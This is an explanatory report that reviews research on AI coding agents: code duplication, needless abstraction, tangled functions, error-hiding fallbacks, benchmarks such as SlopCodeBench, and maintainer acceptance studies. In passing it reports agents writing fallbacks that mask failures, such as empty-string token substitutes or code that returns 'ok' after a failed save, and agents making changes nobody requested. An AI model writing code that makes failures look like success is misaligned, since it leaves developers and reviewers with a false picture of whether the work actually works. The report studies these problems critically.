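In one seaborn chain, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function at turn 4 that centres numbers within groups by subtracting each group's average. The task at turn 5 asked for summaries of centred numbers. The agent read all of its earlier function, then wrote the centring again, along with new code to convert and group the data, so the library now had two versions of the same calculation. The agent's solution passed all ten tests but used 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution. Calling the earlier function may have been less convenient than rewriting it, though, because it returned rows of plain values that the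 new code would have had to unpack.

The measure that rises from 13.8% to 50.8% is cumulative, so it would rise even if agents duplicated code at a constant rate. If every turn had the same 13.8% chance of adding a reimplementation, about 52% of the chains would contain one by turn 5 (1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵). The rise is good evidence that duplicates accumulate when nobody removes them. The falling reuse of the agents' own functions is better evidence that their behaviour got worse.

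Even that fall in reuse may be justified in some cases. Six of the eight combinations passed all the tests in fewer than half of their turns, and a failed turn did not end the chain. An agent that reads a faulty function from an earlier turn may be right not to build on it. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash passed the most tests and also reused the most code, which is consistent with this explanation, but also with reuse helping the agent get the right answer.

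In OpenCode, 25.3% of the chains run with DeepSeek-v4.1-flash contained a reimplementation by turn 5, compared with 69.3% of those run with Qwen3.7-plus.

### Showing agents their earlier code

In the main experiment, each task came with a list of the functions the agents had written before, which they would often lack in ordinary work. Ma and colleagues tested how much the list mattered by running Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode without it, and then with the complete source code from every earlier turn in its place. The agent's earlier files stayed in the project throughout.

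| What the task said about earlier turns | Own functions reused | Library functions read | Chains with a reimplementation by turn 5 | Turns with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 30.4% |
| A list of functions | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 30.4% |
| The full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 27.7% |

The agent reused its own functions about as rarely when given the full source of its earlier code as when it had been told nothing, and almost every chain ended up with a reimplementation. The short list more than doubled reuse, but it also led the agent to explore less and read fewer of the library functions that the list did not cover.

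The list may not account for all of the improvement, because it came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions and the source code did not. All three versions included general instructions to reuse existing modules where that made sense, but a reminder next to the function names could easily have had more effect. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of the list from that of the sentence. They also ran this test with only one model, which was among the weakest at reuse in the main experiment.

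### Who decides what an agent should reuse

All of these reuse rates count only direct calls to the functions that the reference solution calls. An agent gets no credit for reaching one of those functions through another function, or for using a different function that would work equally well.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference solutions, and no person checked whether a maintainer would have solved the tasks the same way. It was instructed to write tasks that a real developer might need but that nobody could solve without reading the library's internal code. Reuse is therefore probably more important in these tasks than in an average one, and the right function is probably harder to find.

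RepoReuse's ban on editing existing files may also cause some of the duplication. A developer who needs part of an existing function can normally move that part into a shared helper and call it from both places. An agent in RepoReuse can only call the whole function or write the part again.

The benchmark has no human comparison either. A developer new to seaborn might also miss a third of the internal functions that a reference solution uses. The benchmark covers five Python libraries and no models from Anthropic or Google, so the rates could be quite different for other libraries and models.

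DesignVerse, a software vendor, found that unmanaged agents used firms' own code less than 60% of the time on legacy systems (Constantin, 2026, *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code*). This is close to the 61.2% for library functions at turn 5, but the two figures may measure quite different things.

### Agents and people in the same project

*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people. It searched 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, for new functions that resembled ones the project already had. The pull requests came from AIDev, the public collection that Gong and colleagues used to study descriptions, so the agents' code comes from models that have since been replaced.

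To catch clones written in different words, the researchers used a model that turns each function into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Functions that do similar things should get similar lists. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every function that existed before the change, and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

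A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction. The researchers used another tool to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed, since these would look like perfect copies.

The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. This does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was duplicated. Most of the difference came from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, which suggests functions that were somewhat alike, and Huang and colleagues did not report checking by hand how many of them did the same job. Agents would also score higher if they simply added more functions per change, because each new function is another chance for a resemblance.

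Agents also added more code, as the paper's title suggests, but the difference was tiny. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents' changes added 23.8 lines on average and people's added 23.0. People removed more lines, 25.5 compared with 16.6, but the researchers mark the difference in removals as statistically significant only for text that runs over several lines.

Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on the 3,858 pull requests. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's work, which were more often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers conclude that reviewers relax because agents' code looks plausible, and so fail to notice that it repeats existing code.

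The study cannot show this, because the researchers did not compare reviewers' reactions to redundant and non-redundant changes. The redundancy scores come from one project, and the emotion data come from all of them. A reviewer who spots a copy can write "we already have a helper for this" in a neutral tone. People may also be less angry with agents because they expect less of them, or because there is no person to be angry with. The emotion model was trained on general English text and may misclassify technical comments. To test for a blind spot, researchers would have to give reviewers changes that contain known copies and count how many the reviewers find.

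### Duplication over time

GitClear, which sells code analytics to software teams, has published figures on code duplication for several years. Its latest analysis, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives the main results.

Duplication, defined as five or more meaningful lines in a row that repeat, rose by 81%. Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse because developers often move code to share it, fell by 70%. Calls to other functions in new commits fell by 35%, and work on code that nobody had touched for over a year fell by 74%. LeadDev also reports a 47% rise in code that hides errors.

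The base year for the fall in work on old code is 2023. LeadDev compares duplication and reuse with levels before AI, but the data begin in 2023, so those figures probably have the same base year. Developers were already using AI that year. Harding (2024), in an earlier GitClear report on code written up to December 2023, described AI assistants as a "cornerstone" used by millions of developers. The figures therefore compare years of less AI use with years of more, and the AI of 2023 mostly suggested lines as people typed.

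A trend like this also cannot show what agents did, because it covers all commits and, according to GitClear, a quarter of them are AI-assisted. If all commits were the same size and the other three quarters duplicated code at the 2023 rate, the AI-assisted quarter would need about 4.2 times that rate to produce an 81% rise overall. This is possible, but people may also have started to copy more code, or GitClear may have gained customers whose projects contain more duplication. Comparing AI-assisted commits with other commits in the same projects would be more informative, though developers may use AI for different kinds of work.

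Some of the falls could happen even if developers change as much old code as before. If they changed 100 lines in 2023, 20 of them in old code, and now change 200 lines, with 20 still in old code, the share falls from 20% to 10%. LeadDev's account does not make clear whether the figures are shares or totals.

GitClear's earlier reports are mainly useful as history. Its *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research* says its 2025 report found that moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to less than 10%, while duplicated code rose from 8% to 18%. Both trends were therefore under way before coding agents were widely used. The slides *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) took their yearly levels of AI use from developer surveys, which cannot show who wrote a particular duplicate.

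In a January 2026 study, GitClear measured AI use directly and found that heavy users produced at least four times as much lasting code as non-users. GitClear attributed part of this gap to the kind of developer who uses AI most, which would also affect any comparison of duplication between users and non-users.

GitClear has a commercial interest in persuading managers to measure their code, and in its study of heavy users it offers to produce the same data for any team that wants it. That does not make its figures wrong, and not all of them are alarming. Harding, its chief executive, told LeadDev that the most recent rise in duplication was smaller than earlier ones, and called this encouraging.

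## Unneeded structure and tangled functions

Coding agents can add structure that nobody needs, such as extra layers, options, packages and fallbacks. They can also leave out structure the program has come to need, packing each new case into one function that keeps growing.

Suppose the web shop wants to text customers when their orders ship. A two-line function is enough:

```python
def notify_shipped(order):
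    send_text(order.phone, f"Order {order.id} has shipped")
```

An agent that overbuilds might write this instead:

```python
class Channel:
    def send(self, order):
        raise NotImplementedError

class TextChannel(Channel):
    def send(self, order):
        send_text(order.phone, f"Order {order.id} has shipped")

class ChannelFactory:
    channels = {"text": TextChannel}

    def create(self, kind):
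        return self.channels[kind]()

def notify_shipped(order, kind="text"):
    ChannelFactory().create(kind).send(order)
```

Both versions send the same message. To find the line that sends it, a reader of the second version has to go from the function to the factory, then to the factory's dictionary, and then to a class. The extra structure is there to support other channels, which the shop doesn't have. Unneeded structure can also take the form of whole packages. Harding of GitClear told LeadDev that AI creates a new package for everything a developer wants.

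Now suppose the agent wrote the short version, and the shop later asked for emails and then for notices about delays. If the agent adds each case wherever it first fits, the result might be this:

```python
def notify(order, event, channel):
    if event == "shipped":
        if channel == "text":
            send_text(order.phone, f"Order {order.id} has shipped")
        elif channel == "email":
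            send_email(order.email, f"Order {order.id} has shipped")
    elif event == "delayed":
        if channel == "text":
            send_text(order.phone, f"Order {order.id} is delayed")
        elif channel == "email":
            send_email(order.email, f"Order {order.id} is delayed")
```

The function has six branches, so its cyclomatic complexity is 7. With four events and three channels it would have 4 + 4 × 3 = 16 branches and a complexity of 17. Whoever adds a channel has to add a branch under every event, and if they forget one, the shop sends nothing and shows no error. Choosing the words and the channel separately avoids most of this:

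```python
MESSAGES = {"shipped": "has shipped", "delayed": "is delayed"}

def notify(order, event, channel):
    text = f"Order {order.id} {MESSAGES[event]}"
    if channel == "text":
        send_text(order.phone, text)
    elif channel == "email":
        send_email(order.email, text)
```

The complexity is now 3, and it stays at 3 however many events the shop adds.

The right amount of structure depends on what the program has to do. The `Channel` classes are a burden while the shop only sends texts, but they might be worth having if it used five channels with different rules. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a classification of coding agents' failures, lists the two faults separately. A "Structural Design Flaw" is necessary logic that is badly structured, and an "Unwarranted Abstraction" is unnecessary design added to a trivial task.

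### Fallbacks that hide errors

A fallback is what a program does or returns when the normal step fails. Some fallbacks are good design. For example, a page that lists a customer's orders should probably still load when the shop's product recommendations are unavailable. A fallback becomes a problem when it makes a failure look like success, as when the agent's code for handling phone numbers replaced a mistyped number with an empty string.

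Windsurf used a similar fallback in Doernenburg's Mac application when it replaced a missing access token with an empty string. In Swift, the language of the application, a question mark after a type means that the value may be missing, and the compiler forces any code that receives the value to handle that case. The empty string removed the compiler error but also this protection, because the compiler cannot distinguish an empty string from a real token. Windsurf's fix also required a change everywhere the program called the function.

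The agent also wrote complicated logic to handle an overlap between users and organisations that exists on GitHub but not on GitLab, and dropped it only after a lot of prompting. Its copies of the code for building web addresses often left out a setting that developers use for testing. According to Doernenburg, the code in these cases worked as intended, so someone who only tried the feature would not have noticed the problems.

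A hidden error is also hard to trace. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives the example of a function that, when it fails to save data, logs a warning but still returns the status "ok". In a shop's software, the next step might then email the customer a confirmation. Someone may discover days later that the order does not exist, several steps away from the code that failed. If the function had raised an error, the program would have stopped at the failed save.

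GitClear's figures suggest that this kind of code has become more common. Its measure of error masking, which it calls obfuscation, was 47% higher in 2026 than in the base year, probably 2023. The measure is the density of three kinds of code:

- blocks that catch errors
- operators that skip a step when a value is missing
- placeholder functions that suppress signs of unexpected input

Harding points out that maintainers eventually have to work out which of these somebody added for a good reason.

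The measure doesn't capture that distinction. The good six-line version of the phone change also catches an error, to show the customer a message, so it would presumably raise the density too. Like GitClear's duplication figures, the measure covers all commits, not only AI-assisted ones.

Parris compared AI-written and human-written files using a scanner that looks for code that misreports failure. It found 0.435 serious problems per file in 955 files attributed to AI and 0.242 per file in 955 human files, a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had the higher rate in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, the ratio was 1.32. The pilot's human files came from projects last changed before 2022, so the age and type of the projects could account for some of the gap.

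What the scanner finds is also open to some doubt. Parris designed it around faults that AI-written code was expected to have, and notes that some of the patterns it flags are intentional. When an AI model checked the same kind of code, it reported about one problem for every 44 that the scanner flagged. Parris takes this as a sign that AI models overlook hidden failures, but it could also mean that most of the flagged patterns were harmless. People would have to check a sample by hand to settle the question.

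Wang and colleagues used two AI judges to assess why some fixes were longer than the human fix. The judges cited overly defensive code as a reason in 20–30% of these longer fixes. This category includes unneeded fallbacks, but also checks that raise errors rather than hide them.

### How SlopCodeBench works

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a codebase that people designed, ask for one change and then discard the result, so they can't show what happens when an agent has to keep building on its own design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) measures this. It first appeared in March 2026, and the enlarged version has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints.

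Each problem works as follows:

1. The agent starts with an empty folder and a written specification. The specification describes what the program should accept and produce, but not how to organise the code.
2. The agent writes the program. It sees a few examples in the specification, but never the tests.
3. The benchmark runs the tests and calculates the quality scores, and shows neither to the agent.
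4. A new session begins with the agent's files and the next specification, but no memory of the earlier conversation. The agent extends its own program.
5. This repeats until the last checkpoint. A problem has between three and eight.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The first version only searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it for the second version and again for the fifth, while one that keeps the language-specific parts separate can mostly add to its existing code.

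Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.3 Spark, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5
- Cursor's Composer 2
- the Chinese models GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7

The agent's main instructions were to implement the specification and keep a list of the packages it used, with no mention of quality. All the programs were in Python.

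### Structural erosion and the verbosity score

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in highly complex functions. The first step is to give every function a complexity mass:

complexity mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root keeps length from dominating. A function that becomes four times as long with no new branches only doubles its mass. Erosion is then a share of the total:

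structural erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| C | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only B has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120 ÷ (16 + 120 + 30) = 120 ÷ 166, or 0.72.

In a small program, the cutoff at 10 can greatly affect measured erosion. If a developer removed two branches from B, its complexity would be 10 and erosion would fall from 0.72 to 0, although the function would be almost as hard to read as before. In a program with hundreds of functions, a change to one of them affects erosion much less.

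The verbosity score is the share of lines that are wasteful or repeated:

verbosity score = lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a clone ÷ all lines

A line that both matches a pattern and is part of a clone counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 lines that match a pattern and 30 clone lines, with 10 lines in both groups, then 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 lines count, and the score is 60 ÷ 200 = 0.30.

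Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to find the wasteful patterns. They based the rules on verbose code they had seen, general good practice and common complaints on social media. Snorkel AI, which helps to fund the benchmark, gives some examples on its public page, *SlopCode Bench*. One rule flags `a < b and b < c`, because Python allows the shorter `a < b < c`. Another flags code that works out the smaller of two values by hand when Python's `min` would do it. A reader would lose little time on any one of these. A verbosity score of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that a developer could delete 30% of the program.

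### How the agents' programs changed

Structural erosion increased in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. The average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.0.

Of the verbosity score's two parts, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. The programs therefore became more verbose mainly because they repeated more code, as they also did in RepoReuse.

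In one function by Claude Opus 4.7, both problems developed together. The task, called forge, was to build a command-line tool that manages resources. At the first checkpoint, the tool's `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard Python component to read the user's options. Its complexity rose at every step, and by the eighth checkpoint `main` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. By the formula, its mass grew from about 80 to about 1,425.

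The agent had dropped the standard component and written its own loop to read the options. A user can type an option as `--role admin` or `--role=admin`, so the loop has two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. One helper function could have handled all seven. After the loop, a long chain of conditions picks the type of resource and then the command, much like the nested `notify` function.

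These programs also often failed their tests. No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem, and the best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the 196 checkpoints. Each checkpoint repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make later checkpoints fail. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for each checkpoint's new features, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1%.

The erosion score describes how a program is organised, but it did little to predict those failures in this benchmark. Its correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint was −0.018, practically zero. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, so agents spent slightly more when they worked on more eroded code. The number of lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502. Changing the cutoff or the way length enters the formula made little difference.

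### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same scores for 473 open-source Python projects. They sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history to follow it over time.

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
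| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The averages for human projects use each project's latest sampled version. A step is one checkpoint for an agent and the gap between two sampled commits for a human project.

Most human projects also became more verbose, and by this count the agents' code was only slightly more likely to do so. The two differed more in how verbose the code was and in how much each increase added. Only 18 of the 473 human projects scored above the agents' average for verbosity. One was Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used AI library, at 0.451. It scores high mostly because it keeps separate files for each type of model, even though the files repeat a lot of code.

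Many human projects have probably included AI-written code in recent years, so the researchers looked for a change around January 2024. In the 321 projects with enough commits on both sides of that date, the typical verbosity score rose by 0.002. Typical erosion rose by 0.014, about half of what an agent added in a single checkpoint, and erosion went up in 59% of the projects. These increases are consistent with a small effect from AI, but most projects slowly become more eroded anyway.

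New benchmark programs may not be comparable to established projects. The benchmark's programs are command-line tools and web services, which need code to read options and direct each command to the right place. In a small program, that code can be a large part of the total. Suppose function B does this job in the three-function program, where erosion was 0.72. Adding 50 simple functions with a mass of 4 each would lower erosion to 120 ÷ 366, or 0.33. That is close to the human average, even though B would be just as tangled as before.

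Human hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33 for erosion, close to the 0.37 average for major projects with at least 10,000. If popularity or polish explained the gap between human projects and agents' programs, the hobby projects should have looked more like the agents' programs. But even a hobby project may be years old and much larger than a program that an agent wrote in a few sessions.

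The rules for wasteful patterns may also favour human-written code. Orlanski and colleagues wrote many of them after looking at verbose agent code, so the rules are probably better at finding agents' bad habits than people's. This would not affect the erosion measure, which doesn't use the rules.

Growth rates are even harder to compare. Each checkpoint adds a whole set of features, while the gap between two sampled commits might cover one small fix or a year of work. The agents had also been told only to meet the specification, while people who maintain a project know they will have to come back to it. Asking the agents for cleaner code lowered both scores from the start, but the scores generally still rose as the programs grew.

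A fair comparison would have people build the same 36 programs in the same stages, without seeing the later specifications. Until someone does that, the figures for agents alone are the stronger evidence. They show that agents' programs usually become more tangled as the agents extend them.

### Scores for later models

Snorkel AI also publishes a leaderboard, which included several newer models by November 2026. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does. The last row repeats the averages for human projects.

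| Model | Effort | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
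| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Human projects | – | – | 0.34 | 0.19 |

All of these verbosity scores are below the older models' average of 0.44, and GPT-6 Astra's best score is below the human average. Erosion has improved much less, with scores still between 0.47 and 0.75, and GPT-6 Sol is worse than the older models' average of 0.68. Newer models seem to have become better at avoiding wasteful and repeated lines, but not consistently better at dividing up large functions.

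Both models tested at two reasoning settings produced better-structured code at the higher setting. Erosion was 0.20 lower for Claude Opus 5.5 at extra high effort than at medium, and 0.14 lower for GPT-6 Astra at its higher setting.

The leaderboard does not list the instructions each agent received. Some of its rows for older models, which are not in the table, match results that Orlanski and colleagues got by telling agents to avoid bloat. If any of the newer runs used similar instructions, their scores would look too good next to the older averages. The leaderboard also has no results for the even newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

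### Measuring needless abstraction

Erosion is designed to detect missing structure, and needless abstraction can improve the score. Suppose an agent adds ten wrappers to the three-function program, each of which only calls another function. With four lines and a complexity of 1, each wrapper has a mass of 2, so erosion falls from 0.72 to 120 ÷ 186, or 0.65. The program is now longer and harder to follow, even though its erosion score has improved. The verbosity score would catch the wrappers only if they matched a rule or repeated each other.

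A more direct approach is to remove code and see whether anything breaks. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, did this with 7,660 successful changes by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks from real projects, and DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages.

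The researchers divided each change into blocks of neighbouring lines. They undid one block at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They also did this with the changes developers had made for the same tasks.

Because tests miss some of what a program should do, Goel and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the code with and without each apparently unneeded block, to see whether its behaviour changed. This allowed them to use two other definitions of needed code on SWE-bench Verified. These are the average shares of code blocks that were unneeded, calculated from the paper's figures:

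| What counts as needed | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without the block (SWE-bench Verified) | 11.3% | 13.6% |
| The tests fail without the block (DeepSWE) | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| As in the first row, or the block changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's version | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| As in the first row, or the block changes behaviour in any way | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Judged by the tests alone, agents left slightly less unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified and about the same amount on DeepSWE. Agents look worse only in the third row, which is biased against them because it uses the developer's version as the standard for behaviour. Any developer block that changes behaviour therefore counts as needed, even if nobody asked for the change, while an agent's block counts only if the developer made the same choice.

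Goel and colleagues used scripts to check 3,559 blocks of agent code that the tests did not need, and found that 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error on unusual input. In 35.5% of the 3,559 blocks, the developer's version behaved the same way, so the block was probably useful and the tests had missed it. In 44.6%, the developer's version behaved as if the block were not there, which suggests a change that nobody had requested. A reviewer can't safely skip or delete any of these blocks without working out what it does.

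The amount of unneeded code varied by model. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 solved about the same share of SWE-bench Verified, 81.4% and 80.6%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task and Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

Outside test files, the typical model changed 9% more lines than developers did, or 14% fewer when counting only code. Of the edits on SWE-bench Verified that the tests did not require or could not check, 61% changed tests, 21% changed code and 13% changed documentation. Many of the new tests were useful. When the researchers inserted small bugs into the agents' code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

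This method is good at finding surplus blocks, but it can miss an unneeded layer around necessary code. In the phone example, only one unchanged line separates the agent's class from the line that uses it, so the method would treat the whole change as a single block. Undoing that block would bring back the old behaviour and fail the tests, so the class would count as needed. Putting the class in a separate file wouldn't help, because the line that uses the class would fail without it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that removing blocks one at a time can give misleading results when blocks depend on each other.

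Wang and colleagues measured needless abstraction more directly, by having AI judges look for it. Their "overengineered" category covers new classes absent from the human fix, options for flexibility that nobody required, wrappers, and preparation for future features. The judges chose it for about 10% of the fixes that were longer than the human fix, making it the least common of the five reasons. The share might be higher for new features, because these were mostly small repairs to established projects, which give an agent little reason to invent new architecture.

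Developers' deletions are another clue to how much agent-written code is unneeded. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Developers deleted 323 of them, or 2.6%, between the opening of the pull request and the merge. But three quarters of the pull requests were never revised. In the rest, developers deleted 9.9% of the functions.

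These deletions are an imperfect measure of needless code. Developers may have deleted some functions because the requirements changed, and a needless function that nobody noticed counts as needed. The deleted functions tended to be longer and to have longer names, but they did not necessarily look bad. GPT-4o predicted that one of them, which converted a list of records from a cloud service, would survive review, and praised its clear names and good practices. A reviewer has to know the rest of the program to see that such a function isn't needed.

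AI models also seem to create too little structure sometimes. *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) found that programs designed entirely by AI had fewer classes, fewer layers of inheritance (classes built on other classes), and represented fewer of the concepts the programs were about. The paper suggests that these designs were too simple. More specific design guidance generally produced more classes, spread the work more evenly among them, and reduced the density of common design faults, especially inside functions.

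## Would a maintainer accept the change?

An ordinary test suite can't detect bloat, because a change passes the same tests with or without it. Tests could in principle detect overbuilding that changes behaviour, but someone would have to write a test for a feature nobody asked for. In the phone example, a test with an invalid number would expose the fallback. If the agent then fixed the fallback, every test would pass even though the class and the copied checks were still there.

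Maintainers can reject a change because it is verbose, full of jargon or overbuilt, so their decisions could be a measure of these problems. Many of these decisions are public on GitHub.

### What the public record leaves out

Merge rates depend heavily on the kind of work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 84% of agents' documentation changes, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements in the public collection that Watanabe and colleagues used. An agent that mostly writes documentation will look better by merge rate than one that mostly fixes bugs, even if their work is equally good.

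Pull request records often give no reason for a rejection. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which examined 717 agent pull requests by hand, concludes that an agent can't be judged by outcomes alone, because a rejection may result from the project's workflow or an unrecorded decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' performance fixes, found no visible reason for 33% of rejections. It also cites 2014 research on 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's earlier contact with a project and its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

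The known reasons that ag


 pull requests go unmerged often have nothing to do with bloat. Among 8,106 bug-fix pull requests involving agents, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) links the unmerged ones to failing tests, incomplete fixes, workflow and timing.

### METR's experiment

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed several of these complications in an experiment it published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

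The experiment worked as follows:

1. METR selected changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. It assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed them.
2. It uploaded each change to a private copy of the project, restored to its state before the original fix.
3. A maintainer reviewed the change on GitHub without being told who had written it, then either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason.
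4. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes, which the projects had merged years earlier or more recently as the real fixes for these tasks.

METR tested the assumption that changes that fail the tests are invalid, using a small set of 31 failed changes across 27 tasks. Maintainers found a valid change among the failures for only one task.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes. METR used this as the baseline for what a good change could expect:

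adjusted acceptance = share of the agent's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance is 50%.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

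The baseline rests on only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. Given the averages above, a baseline of 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and a baseline of 80% would widen it to about 29. The gap almost certainly exists, but its exact size is uncertain.

It is less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the adjusted acceptance rate. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a very wide margin of error.

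### How many rejections were about bloat

METR sorted the rejections into four groups by main reason: the change did not fix the problem, it broke other code, it worked but fell short on code quality, or no reason was documented.

METR charts these reasons separately for each model and gives no overall percentage for code quality in its text. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality, whereas the older model's changes had more often failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

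These results don't show how many changes the maintainers rejected for bloat, because the code quality category groups verbose code together with poor style and departures from the project's standards. A maintainer would have picked that category whether the problem was a needless class or a badly chosen name in a short change.

The study's design also hid some of the excess. METR recorded only one main reason for each rejection, so a change that was both wrong and bloated counted only as wrong. METR also deleted stray debugging files before the review and asked maintainers to ignore the project's test requirements, which the agents had not been told to meet. The tasks were small, with human changes averaging about 17 lines, which left little room for unnecessary architecture.

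METR warns against reading the results as a limit on what agents can do. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and all of them have successors. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the change and resubmit it. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The human changes also had an advantage because they were the final versions that the projects had merged.

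The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. They may also have recognised some human changes from the project's history or guessed that other changes came from an AI. Seeing several attempts at the same task did not seem to make them stricter or more lenient.

### How FrontierCode grades a change

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the AI company Cognition that tries to capture maintainers' standards in advance, because they can't review every new model's code by hand. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and set out what a change must do before they would merge it. The agent gets a short task description and the project's general guidelines, and has to infer the rest from the code.

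FrontierCode then checks the agent's change in several ways:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs tests that the agent has not seen. For open-ended tasks, an AI model first adapts names and other details so that a valid solution does not fail over wording. |
| Effects on existing code, and basic tidiness | Runs the project's build, lint and style commands. |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original, unfixed code, where they must fail. |
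| Scope | Limits which files the agent may change, how many lines it may change or add, and sometimes which part of a file it may touch. |
| Code quality | An AI model compares the change with a written criterion, such as following the project's conventions. |

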